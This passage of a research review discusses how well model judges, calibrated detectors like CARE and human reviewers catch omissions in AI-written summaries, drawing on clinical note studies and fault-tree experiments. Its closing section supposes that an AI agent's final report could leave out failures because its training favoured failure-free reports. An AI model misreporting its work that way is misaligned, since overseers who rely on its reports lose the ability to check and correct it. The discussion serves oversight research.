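If 100 notes out of 1,000 had an omission, the pipeline would correctly flag about 25 and wrongly flag about 24, while the prompt would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 56. The prompt's price advantage is smaller than it looks, because three runs cost about $0.14. The pipeline also costs less per note when several notes cover the same consultation, because it extracts and audits the facts only once.

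The pipeline names the missing fact, so a reviewer can look it up immediately. The prompt's rule uses only the score, although the prompt also asks for a list of omissions. The rule's threshold is also hard to adjust, because flagging only scores below 9 reduces false alarms to 0.9% but lowers detection to 14.3%.

Reasoning helped some other prompts too. The table gives paired scores for the 131 omissions in the consultations set aside for testing.

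| Method | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question about support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same question with the pipeline's list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| A detailed prompt written by hand, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA's prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Simpler pipeline | 0.786 | not tested |

Reasoning closed nearly half the gap between asking the plain question and using the simpler pipeline. It helped more on Chen and colleagues' word lists, where a short rule determined which words belonged.

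With reasoning, the plain question did as well as GEPA's prompt. This weakens Fox and colleagues' claim that the prompt is a second, independent route to list-then-check. They did not test whether the model would also give intact notes a 10 when asked the plain question, which would allow the same rule to be used. If it did, the improvement would come from reasoning in general rather than from the instruction to make an inventory.

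### A second model

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, like GPT-5.4, was worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content. When the researchers repeated part of the work with Gemini, using two judge designs, its paired scores were 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content, and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions.

However, Gemini did much better at flagging single notes. When asked the plain question once, with a score from 0 to 10, it flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the intact ones. Counting any score below 10 as a flag raises these figures to 44.9% and 9.6%. The false alarm rate is then still within the researchers' 10% limit, and the detection rate is higher than either of their recommended methods achieved with GPT-5.4. They warn that this threshold works only because Gemini gives intact notes a 10, but GEPA's prompt has the same weakness.

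The failure of open questions is therefore partly specific to GPT-5.4 answering without reasoning. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of reasoning.

With Gemini doing the first check in step 3, list-then-check still did better than the plain question, but by a smaller margin. It flagged 22.1% of the notes with an omission, compared with 16.5% for the plain question, and both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The difference is about seven notes out of 131, and list-then-check was run only once. GEPA's prompt gave similar results on both models, with 34.4% detection and 6.4% false alarms on Gemini.

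### Notes from commercial scribes

Each flawed note in the benchmark has one planted error, but real notes are messier. The companion study, *One note in three* (2026), ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and verified 618 errors. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error. Fox and colleagues then used the benchmark's rules to test their methods on 87 of these notes with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error.

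| Method | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| GEPA's prompt with reasoning, one run | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All the rates are higher than on the benchmark, partly because real notes leave out more. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 absent facts per note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. The 174 notes are also not known to be complete. In *One note in three*, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the review instructions, so some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions.

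Some correct flags may also have been for the wrong reason. The 87 notes contained 284 verified errors of all kinds, and the best of the eight judges is good at finding false statements, which could explain why it did so much better here than on the benchmark.

Lowering the threshold for GEPA's prompt to scores below 8 gave 32.2% detection and 5.2% false alarms, better than the ordinary judge's results. The researchers chose this threshold using the same notes, so it may not work as well on new ones. With the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. To set a threshold, a hospital would need carefully checked notes from its own scribe.

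In 34 of the 45 flagged notes with a verified omission, the pipeline named a fact that matched the omission, judging by shared words. This is the best evidence that the pipeline works outside the benchmark, because the scribes left these facts out themselves. But the researchers didn't adjust its rule for real notes, and its false-alarm rate of up to 22.4% is well above their limit.

### Is the comparison circular?

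The pipeline and the benchmark both start with a list of facts from the transcript, and Claude Opus 5 writes both lists. The pipeline might do well because its list resembles the one used to choose which facts to remove.

Fox and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it with three pieces of evidence. They built a simple version of list-then-check modeled on RAGAS, an open-source evaluation library, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts. On the same notes, it had a paired score of 0.801, as good as the best run of their simpler pipeline. They also point out that the model's lists included nearly all the facts on the human authors' lists. Finally, the physician author reviewed ten notes on which the full pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician did not know which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every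 time. In one case, the judge had passed a note that left out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

The first reply shows that the result doesn't depend on shared prompts or on one model. But the researchers mostly removed facts that a language model had listed, which is a deeper problem. If all language models tend to overlook some kind of important fact, the benchmark will contain few omissions of that kind, and every list-then-check method will look better than it is. The comparison with human lists partly addresses this, but the researchers wrote those consultations and lists themselves. The scribes' notes also partly address it, although models did the first search for omissions there too. The researchers acknowledge that no outside clinician has confirmed that leaving out the removed facts makes a note deficient.

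They also cite independent work on a different task by DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026). *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* tested whether models can recognize incomplete answers from medical chatbots. An answer was incomplete if it left out something whose absence could harm the patient. In one dataset, clinicians had marked omissions in 540 answers. In the other, GPT-4.1 had compared 1,281 answers with criteria written by clinicians.

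Judges based on Llama 3.3, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini had AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one circular test. Clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, which is no better than choosing answers at random.

Adding examples to the prompt mostly made the judges flag more. With a three-point scale on the second dataset, the examples raised Llama's recall from 4% to 47% and its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.63, although DeLucia and colleagues describe AUROC as flat. For GPT-5 Mini, recall rose but AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.58, so the examples didn't help consistently.

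These results support the finding that open questions about completeness work badly, but they don't support list-then-check. When a model wrote a checklist for each question in the first dataset and then checked the answer against it, AUROC was 0.50 or 0.51. On the second dataset, checklists scored 0.85 to 0.93, but that test was circular because the same clinicians' criteria had determined which answers counted as complete.

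The checklists probably failed on the first dataset because the model had only the patient's question to work from. A question about exercise in pregnancy doesn't include the warnings a good answer should give, so the model has to think of them itself. When it checks a consultation note, it can look through the transcript for facts the note should mention, such as an allergy.

A judge can also be right that an answer is incomplete but differ from a clinician on what is missing. When both called an answer incomplete, they gave the same main reason in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different reasons in 30.2%, according to GPT-5 Mini, which compared the explanations. In one case, the clinician wanted a pregnant woman warned about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge's explanation cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. A revision based on the judge's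 explanation would still have lacked the warning about weights.

### Facts that appear twice

Both of Fox and colleagues' methods failed on the 57 notes that were missing the main statement of a fact but still restated it in full elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of them. GEPA's prompt flagged four (7.0%), which is close to its false-alarm rate.

This happens because the pipeline checks whether the note contains the fact, which it does. The instructions for the simpler pipeline even state that a fact in an unexpected section counts as present. In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the whole benchmark, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Typically, a fact is missing from the patient's history but still appears in the doctor's reasoning.

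These are closer to misplaced facts than to omissions, so the methods were arguably right not to flag them. Excluding these 57 notes raises detection to 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for GEPA's prompt.

More reasoning didn't help with these notes. When Gemini did the checking, the full pipeline's paired score rose to 0.636, but its rule still flagged none of the 33 such notes. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, and their published data include the section labels needed to try it. That would require a list of which facts belong in each section, as well as which belong in the note at all. A longer version of the backup summary could have the same problem if it mentioned the failed restore under "Next steps" but not under "Test results". A check of the whole summary would find nothing missing, but a manager who read only the results would miss the failure.

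## Choosing how many possible omissions to show a reviewer

The threshold on a detector's scores determines how many source sentences a reviewer has to read, and if there are too many, the summary saves no time. Lin and colleagues used fixed numbers of candidates, giving clinicians the top ten, so the workload was known in advance but the share of omissions found was not. In CARE, from Bedi and colleagues, the user instead limits the share of omissions that may go unseen, and a calibration procedure determines how much the reviewer has to read.

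### Two scores and two thresholds

GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance (essential, relevant or not relevant) and five times for coverage by the summary (omitted, partly covered or covered). The ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0, and their averages give an importance score and a non-coverage score. CARE shows the reviewer a sentence only if its importance is at least τ and its non-coverage is at least γ.

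Suppose the technicians' report on the backup system also mentions that the vendor's warranty excludes lost data, and the summary leaves this out as well. The manager's summary now has four omissions. With both thresholds at 0.3, invented scores might work out like this:

| Sentence in the report | Importance | Non-coverage | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of five trial restores worked. | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
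| The failed restore lost two days of billing records. | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
| The vendor promises a fix but gives no date. | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| The warranty excludes lost data. | 0.2 | 1.0 | No |
| The system costs a third less than the old one. | 0.8 | 0.0 | No |
| The team met on Tuesdays. | 0.0 | 1.0 | No |

CARE measures its failures with a loss:

loss = true omissions not shown / all true omissions.

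Here the reviewer sees three of the four omissions, so the loss is 0.25. Lowering τ to 0.2 would also show the omitted warranty and bring the loss to 0. A document without omissions has a loss of 0.

### Testing the thresholds in a fixed order

To choose the thresholds, CARE needs calibration documents in which the true omissions are already labeled. Each threshold can take 21 values from 0 to 1, which makes 441 pairs. For a target loss of 15%, the procedure is:

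1. Before looking at any results, sort the pairs by the sum of their two thresholds. The first pair, 0 and 0, shows the whole source and cannot miss anything.
2. Take the next pair and calculate its average loss on the calibration documents. Then calculate how probable so low an average would be if the pair's true average loss were above 15%.
3. If that probability is at most 5%, certify the pair and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.
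4. From the certified pairs, use the one that shows the fewest sentences.

The method comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which explains why the order matters. If someone tested all 441 pairs separately and every pair was too risky, about 22 could still pass by luck. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test much harder to pass. With a fixed order, CARE can certify a pair that is too risky only if it wrongly passes the first such pair in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This limit covers all the certified pairs together, so CARE can pick the one that requires the least work without further correction.

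CARE guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the chosen thresholds have an average loss of at most 15% over all documents of the same kind. The 95% refers to chance variation between calibration samples. If many hospitals each calibrated CARE on their own random sample, we would expect at least 95% of them to get thresholds that meet the target.

CARE needs at least 19 calibration documents to certify with 95% confidence that the average loss is at most 15%. The loss for one document cannot exceed 1, so if the average were above 15%, more than 15% of documents would have some loss. The chance that *n* random documents all had no loss would then be below 0.85ⁿ. This bound is 0.054 for 18 documents, which is just over the 5% limit, and 0.046 for 19. A target of 5% average loss would need 59 documents. With too few documents, CARE shows the whole source.

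Calibration needs at least 19 documents, and using more leaves the reviewer fewer sentences to read. For discharge notes averaging about 115 sentences, CARE showed 99 sentences after calibration on 25 documents, 79 after 100 and 71 after 350.

### Why the second threshold can't come later

Suppose the company calibrates only the importance threshold. The manager then sees the sentence about price, which the summary already covers, so someone adds a coverage threshold to hide it. But the judge may wrongly count "all nightly backups ran" as covering the trial restores and give the sentence about them a non-coverage score of 0.2. The new threshold then hides that sentence too, and the loss rises from 1/4 to 2/4. The calibration didn't count omissions hidden by the coverage threshold, so its guarantee no longer applies.

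When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the average loss on their five collections ranged from 18.8% to 49.8%, above the 15% target. Using importance alone keeps the guarantee, but the reviewer must also read important sentences that the summary already contains. This method showed the reviewer 1.1 to 2.3 times as many sentences as CARE did.

### Results on five collections

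Llama 3.3, an open model, wrote the summaries. GPT-5 labeled the true omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide to what was important. The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the documents into calibration and test sets.

| Source | Average length (sentences) | Share of source shown | Labeled omissions shown | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26.4% | 90.4% | 2.0% |
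| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 29.3% | 88.7% | 5.7% |
| Discharge notes | 115 | 62.0% | 89.5% | 10.4% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72.2% | 92.1% | 7.4% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 359 | 65.7% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

CARE met its target for every kind of source, showing the reviewer 89% to 92% of the labeled omissions. The reviewer had to read 26% to 29% of the text for the two short kinds of source and 62% to 72% for the three long kinds, whose summaries are also much more condensed.

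Showing the reviewer a random 62% of the sentences in the discharge notes would reveal about 62% of the omissions. CARE revealed 89.5% by showing the same share, which is a modest improvement for so much reading. In 16 discharge notes that clinicians also labeled, GPT-5 marked only about 15% of the sentences as omissions. If those notes are typical, more than three quarters of the sentences CARE showed were not omissions.

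### When the reviewer must reread most of the source

Calibration can't improve a poor detector, so it compensates by making the reviewer read more. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, as the judge, CARE still met its target on the doctor–patient conversations, but it showed the reviewer 83.5% of the text.

The guarantee adds little reading on long documents. Bedi and colleagues also tried choosing the pair of thresholds that showed the fewest sentences while meeting the target on the calibration documents, without the fixed-order test. CARE showed 8% to 9% more sentences than this method on the three long collections. The difference was larger on short sources, at 58% for conversations and about 150% for radiology findings, although the latter amounts to about one extra sentence per report. Reducing the reading on long documents requires a better judge of what is missing. Removing repetition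 would also help, since about 19% of the sentences shown for notes from whole hospital stays repeated something the reviewer had already seen.

The same difficulty appears outside medicine. In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) built summaries by deleting sentences whose importance scores fell below a calibrated threshold. They required at least 80% of documents to keep at least 80% of their important sentences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring importance, they could delete only 26% of the sentences in news articles, although just 10% counted as important. They could delete 49% of the sentences in customer service conversations.

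Researchers who screen large collections of papers must also decide when to stop reading. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticizes rules that certify recall because they ignore the effort needed to reach it. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) adds that a recall target can force people to keep reading after new evidence has stopped changing the answer. Similarly, a manager who has seen the failed restore and the lost billing records may already have decided not to buy, and learning about the warranty would change nothing. But the manager can't know whether facts still unseen would change the decision.

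CARE's guarantee seems useful for short sources. For long ones, its main value is in showing that the detector saves a hospital only about a third of the reading. A hospital without time for the other two thirds could accept a lower recall. On the discharge notes, thresholds chosen for the best F1 showed reviewers 26% of the text, including 59% of the omissions, but with no guarantee.

### What the average hides

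Documents without omissions count as successes, which makes the 15% target looser than it sounds. If 80% of documents had no omissions, a detector could miss three quarters of the omissions in the rest and still have an average loss of 15%. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated importance alone for the radiology findings, the average loss was 7.6%, well within the target, but the reviewer would have missed a third of the labeled omissions.

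A reviewer can also miss omissions in a particular document even when the average loss is low. CARE left at least one omission unseen in 56% of the biomedical articles, 63% of the discharge notes and 94% of the hospital stays. These documents often have many omissions, so missing one adds little to the loss. Missing one adds more in short documents, such as the conversations. Most conversations had no loss, but in the worst 1% CARE showed none of the omissions.

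The loss weights all omissions equally, as plain completeness does. Bedi and colleagues say the method could weight documents by severity, but they had no clinically validated weights.

Finally, the guarantee covers only documents like those used for calibration. When the researchers applied thresholds set on one collection to another, the average loss stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. This is encouraging, but it depended on CARE usually keeping the loss somewhat below the target, so a hospital should still calibrate on its own documents.

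### Labels made by a model

CARE controls the share of omissions that GPT-5 labeled, which may differ from the omissions a clinician would care about. Two clinicians labeled some of the same documents. On discharge notes, their labels agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.85 and with GPT-5's at 0.80. On conversations, the F1 scores were 0.72 and 0.66.

The researchers took the thresholds calibrated on GPT-5's labels and recalculated the loss using each of the two clinicians' labels. On discharge notes, the loss was just under 10% with either clinician's labels. On conversations, it was 6.7% with one clinician's labels and 21.0% with the other's, and the second figure is above the target. These estimates come from only 15 or 16 documents of each kind.

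Random labeling errors may do less damage than consistent ones. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests a related guarantee on models that describe images. Randomly reversing 15% of the calibration labels made the system more cautious. Its error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but it declined to answer 77% of the time instead of 25%. A consistent bias could instead make the thresholds too permissive. CARE is not penalized for hiding content that GPT-5 never labels as important, which is similar to the problem with the habits OmitEHR inherits from clinicians. GPT-5-mini might well give such content low scores too, since the two models are closely related.

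One of Bedi and colleagues' examples shows how odd the labels can be. Louis, a 58-year-old man with heart failure, became short of breath while playing tennis. CARE shows six of the 38 turns in his conversation with the doctor, including both labeled omissions: that he has no vision problems after cataract surgery, and that he is doing well after that surgery and a skin cancer removal. CARE also shows his remark that he felt dizzy about six hours after getting home. The summary mentions the dizziness but not the delay. GPT-5 labeled the remark as covered and unimportant, so it counts as a false alarm, though a doctor might find it more useful than either labeled omission.

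### Seventy-five clinician reviews

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether showing possible omissions helps reviewers. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of conversations or discharge notes, with the source alongside. They highlighted important missing content and then edited the summary. CARE's flags appeared in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random.

| Measure | Without CARE | With CARE |
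|---|---|---|
| Labeled omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Labeled omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Labeled omissions flagged by CARE | – | 56.7% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% is partly automatic, because an omission counts as detected once CARE flags it, even if the clinician ignores the flag. The clinicians' own detection, a better measure of whether they noticed more, rose by 9.9 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.08). The gain was also uneven, with one clinician going from 70% to 71% and another from 20% to 33%.

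The clinicians showed no sign of having stopped looking for omissions themselves. They found 22.3% of the labeled omissions without a flag from CARE. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people using automated systems in fields such as aviation have overlooked problems that the system failed to flag. Three clinicians are too few to rule this out for CARE, and all three co-authored the CARE paper.

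The study used an earlier version of CARE, which in the main tests flagged far fewer of the omissions than the calibrated version did. It therefore provides little evidence about the calibrated thresholds or how clinicians would cope with the longer lists those thresholds produce. Even the earlier version displayed about 25 omission flags per review. Only 17.7% of those flags matched a labeled omission, as did 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights.

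The finished summaries were no more complete with CARE than without it. When GPT-5 relabeled 70 of them, the omission rate was about 12 percentage points lower after editing, with or without the flags. One clinician reported rewriting most of the summaries from scratch and so relying less on the flags.

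## How often human reviewers notice missing content

The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study highlighted only about half of the labeled omissions when they had the source but no flags from CARE. People clearly miss omissions, but it is less clear whether they, like many model judges, catch false statements far more often than missing facts. Few experiments have tested people on both, and the best-known evidence comes from a study of cars that fail to start.

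### Pruned fault trees

Engineers estimate risks with fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Someone has to decide which branches to draw, and designers can overlook ways a system could fail. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which failed in several early flights because its designers had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

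The same three researchers had already tested how people respond to an incomplete tree, in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). They showed 93 college students a tree with six branches of reasons why a car might not start: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. A seventh category covered all other problems. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities, then asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures each category would cause.

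Removing a branch from the tree doesn't stop cars from failing for that reason, so its share should move to "other". With the full tree, students attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked the first three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "other".

| Group and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the pruned tree | "Other" after full adjustment |
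|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" with one pruned tree and 28% with the second. Most of the rest went to the branches they could still see. When the starting system, ignition and mischief were missing, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. A summary that omits some risks could also make the remaining risks look like the whole list and the system look safer.

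The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with the students' 16% for the same pruned tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were, which seems a little harsh. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

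The participants in these experiments each saw only one version of the tree and had no source to check it against. They were in the position of a manager who reads only the backup summary and has to judge how much else might be wrong. The experiments are weaker evidence of how well a reviewer would do with the technicians' report at hand.

### Explanations for the bias

Later researchers called this failure to adjust the pruning bias and disagreed about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

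- Availability: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring few to mind.
- Ambiguity: some causes fit more than one category. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably count a bad connection to the starter as a battery problem.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes.

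They found that availability was a broad threat to people's estimates, and that ambiguity added to the problem when the tree's designer couldn't eliminate it. People had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but these explained none of the bias. This is a little surprising, since trust in the author seems an obvious reason not to look for omissions. It suggests that telling reviewers to distrust a summary may not help much if they still can't think of what is missing.

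*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) proposes that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. This explanation doesn't depend on what people can recall. Each category starts at about 14% when there are seven and at 25% when there are four. Removing three categories therefore removes three starting shares, and the problems they covered have to fit into the single share for "other". Five studies supported the general pattern, which the earlier explanations could not fully account for.

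Equal starting shares can't fully explain the students' answers either. A student who started "other" at 25% and moved partway toward 46.8% or 61.1% would have ended above 25%, but the two groups averaged 14.0% and 22.7%. The full-tree figures may themselves be too high, because the four categories that should combine into "other" would have started with a total of 57%. Even so, no simple mixture of equal shares and one fixed set of beliefs produces both sets of answers. The students probably also failed to think of the missing causes.

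Under either explanation, the list in front of people influences their judgment too much, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the main problem is recall, reviewers need prompts that bring missing facts to mind. If the main problem is the number of categories, combining or splitting checklist items could change how complete the same summary seems.

Asking people to think of more missing items can backfire. In an experiment from *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people asked for more reasons for a failure attributed a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked for fewer. The longer task felt harder, and participants seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In further experiments, this feeling influenced people who knew little about the subject, while people who knew more relied on the reasons they had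 recalled. A reviewer new to backup systems who is asked to name ten possible omissions and gets stuck after three might wrongly conclude that the summary is nearly complete. Nobody in these experiments reviewed a summary, so this is only a possible effect.

Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias in both papers but did not remove it. People who knew more still gave too little to the missing categories, and even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes drawing up such lists, tended toward equal shares. Together with the mechanics' results, this is fairly good evidence that expertise helps people allow for what a list leaves out, but not by enough to rely on.

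### Reviewers with a model's critiques

Reviewers who have the source can look for a missing fact instead of imagining what it might be. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether a language model could help reviewers do this. They trained a model to write short critiques of summaries, each pointing out one flaw. The summaries answered questions about stories, news and encyclopedia articles.

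One sample critique concerns an omission. A story describes a quiet, hard-working king who turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. When asked about the setting, the model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The missing fact changes how a reader understands the rest of the summary.

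In the main experiment, paid reviewers saw a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question and a summary, and wrote down as many flaws as they could find. In half of the reviews, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries were written by the model, some by people doing their best, and some by people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to notice. Six reviewers worked on each question, and each saw one kind of summary, with or without critiques.

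Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the critiques concerned coverage, meaning the summary lacked relevant information from the passage. The number of coverage flaws found also rose most, while the number of inaccuracies found rose only modestly. With the critiques, reviewers found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

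This doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers had overlooked important omissions. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the model had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary. In one published sample, the question is what is strange about a story, and the summary answers that the story's world has an eighth day. The model suggested adding that not everyone lives in all eight days, and a reviewer marked this as helpful. The suggestion is reasonable, but many readers would be satisfied without it.

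The deliberately misleading summaries are a better test because their writers had recorded the intended flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with help. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the improvement is probably real but could plausibly be from 4 to 32 points. The help did not appear to make reviewers careless about what they accepted, since the writers judged 71% of the flaws found with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those found without it.

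The writers had instructions to vary the flaws, so that some subtly contradicted the passage and others left out important details that were easy to overlook. Saunders and colleagues don't say how many of each the writers produced, so the 27% of flaws that reviewers found can't be used as a detection rate for omissions. If half of the flaws were omissions, reviewers might have found 27% of each kind, or 54% of the contradictions and none of the omissions. The researchers published the intended critiques, so someone could sort them by type of flaw and calculate separate rates.

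The instructions probably also made omissions harder to find. Reviewers were supposed to cover all the possible flaws, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Reading selectively is an efficient way to check a statement in the summary, but a reviewer who stops early can't notice that the summary leaves out a later paragraph.

The model's help added very little time to the reviews. In an earlier trial, reviewers without help spent 6.3 minutes on a summary and found an average of 0.74 flaws. With eight critiques, they found 1.31 flaws in the same time, and with four, they found 1.06 in slightly less. The main limitation is that the model was trained on critiques by the same pool of reviewers. Its critiques could remind them of kinds of omission they sometimes overlook, but were less likely to point out a kind they never mention.

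### Physicians and drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested professionals on both omissions and factual errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies in a simulation. Four of the drafts had problems, including factual errors and potentially harmful omissions. The physicians could edit the drafts before sending them, and the researchers checked whether the edits had fixed the problems.

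On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the four flawed drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. At least 13 missed each flawed draft.

Twenty physicians each reviewed four flawed drafts, which gave them 80 chances in total to fix a problem, and they missed about 53. If at least 13 physicians missed the problem in each draft, that accounts for 52 of the misses and leaves only about one more. The detection rate must therefore have been almost the same for all four drafts, between about 30% and 35%. This means the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, whichever drafts contained the omissions.

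The equal rates are striking, but they come from only four drafts. Even with two drafts of each kind, there would be only 40 decisions about omissions and 40 about factual errors, so a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction could be due to chance. The choice of examples matters even more. An obvious omission and a subtle error could have the same detection rate even if omissions are usually harder to find, and having more physicians read the same drafts would not solve that problem.

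The researchers also measured whether physicians corrected problems, which is not quite the same as whether they noticed them. A physician who noticed that a warning was missing but considered it unnecessary would count as having missed it, while one who rewrote the whole message out of habit might have fixed a problem without noticing it.

A reply to a patient also differs from a summary in that its content depends partly on the physician's own knowledge of what should be said. A missing warning may therefore not appear in any document the physician could consult. But a physician who has written hundreds of similar replies has a good idea of what to expect in the next one, which could make omissions easier to notice than in a summary of an unfamiliar report.

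### Reviewing notes from AI scribes

A clinician who checks an AI scribe's note has usually taken part in the conversation it summarizes. Even so, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI tools for clinical notes in *For the record* and concluded that omissions may be especially difficult for clinicians to identify. They based this on simulation studies in which serious errors persisted, but gave no separate detection rates for omissions and false statements.

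The same review reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is far better than the physicians did with the drafted replies, though the errors were probably quite different. In one of the review's examples, a speech recognition system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that mistake at once. If the system had dropped the instruction instead, the rest of the note could still have read normally.

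A clinician who was in the room has an advantage as a reviewer, but checks the note against memory. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which is long enough to read and correct a note but probably not to go back through the whole conversation. A clinician who has forgotten a detail is then no more likely to notice that it is missing than someone who never heard it.

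Clinicians may also be used to incomplete notes. The review cites nursing research in which staff never recorded 50.5% of the patient problems they discussed aloud. In direct comparisons, AI tools were less likely than clinicians to omit information, but more likely to add unnecessary or invented details. A clinician who normally writes shorter notes may notice that a fact is missing from the AI's version and not consider it a problem. Studies that count only corrections can't distinguish this from failing to notice the omission.

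### Comparing omissions with false statements

The fault-tree experiments seem to show that people are especially bad at noticing missing content, while the physicians missed omissions and factual errors about equally often. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the fault-tree experiments never tested false content. A fair comparison would have included a tree with an irrelevant branch, such as worn tires as a reason a car won't start. If people had assigned a substantial share of failures to worn tires, they would have been too trusting of the list in general, not just bad at noticing what it lacked.

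The fault-tree experiments are convincing for what they tested, because the effect was large, it appeared with two different pruned trees, and several later groups of researchers found it again. The evidence from the physicians is much weaker as a comparison of the two kinds of flaw, but it comes from experts doing something close to their normal work. It is better evidence that reviewers miss a great deal than that they miss both kinds equally.

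A likely reason for the equal rates is that the physicians looked up very little. A false statement is easier to catch than an omission only if the reviewer checks it. If the backup summary falsely said that all the trial restores had worked, a manager who trusted it and never opened the technicians' report would accept that statement as readily as they would overlook the missing restores. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

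The gap between how often reviewers notice false statements and how often they notice omissions should therefore depend on how they use the source. It should be small for reviewers who don't open the source, and largest for those who look up the summary's statements one by one, because that exposes false statements but not omissions. It should shrink again for reviewers who check whether each fact in the source appears in the summary. This is a prediction, because none of these studies varied how reviewers used the source, but it fits their findings. It also means that telling reviewers to verify every statement could improve their work while barely helping them notice omissions.

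Knowing the subject helps in a different way, because experts already expect some of the content. A physician expects a note to mention allergies, and a mechanic who sees no ignition branch may remember that ignitions fail. But experts won't know to expect facts specific to one case, such as the lost billing records.

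## What omissions mean for overseeing AI through summaries

People who give long tasks to an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files by itself, often check the work by reading the agent's final report. That report is a summary, and its source is the log of the agent's commands, their results and the files it changed. If an agent had tested the backup system, the manager would probably read the report and never open the log. The report might omit the lost billing records because an earlier summary had dropped them, or because the agent's training had favored reports without failures.

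### Loss through layers

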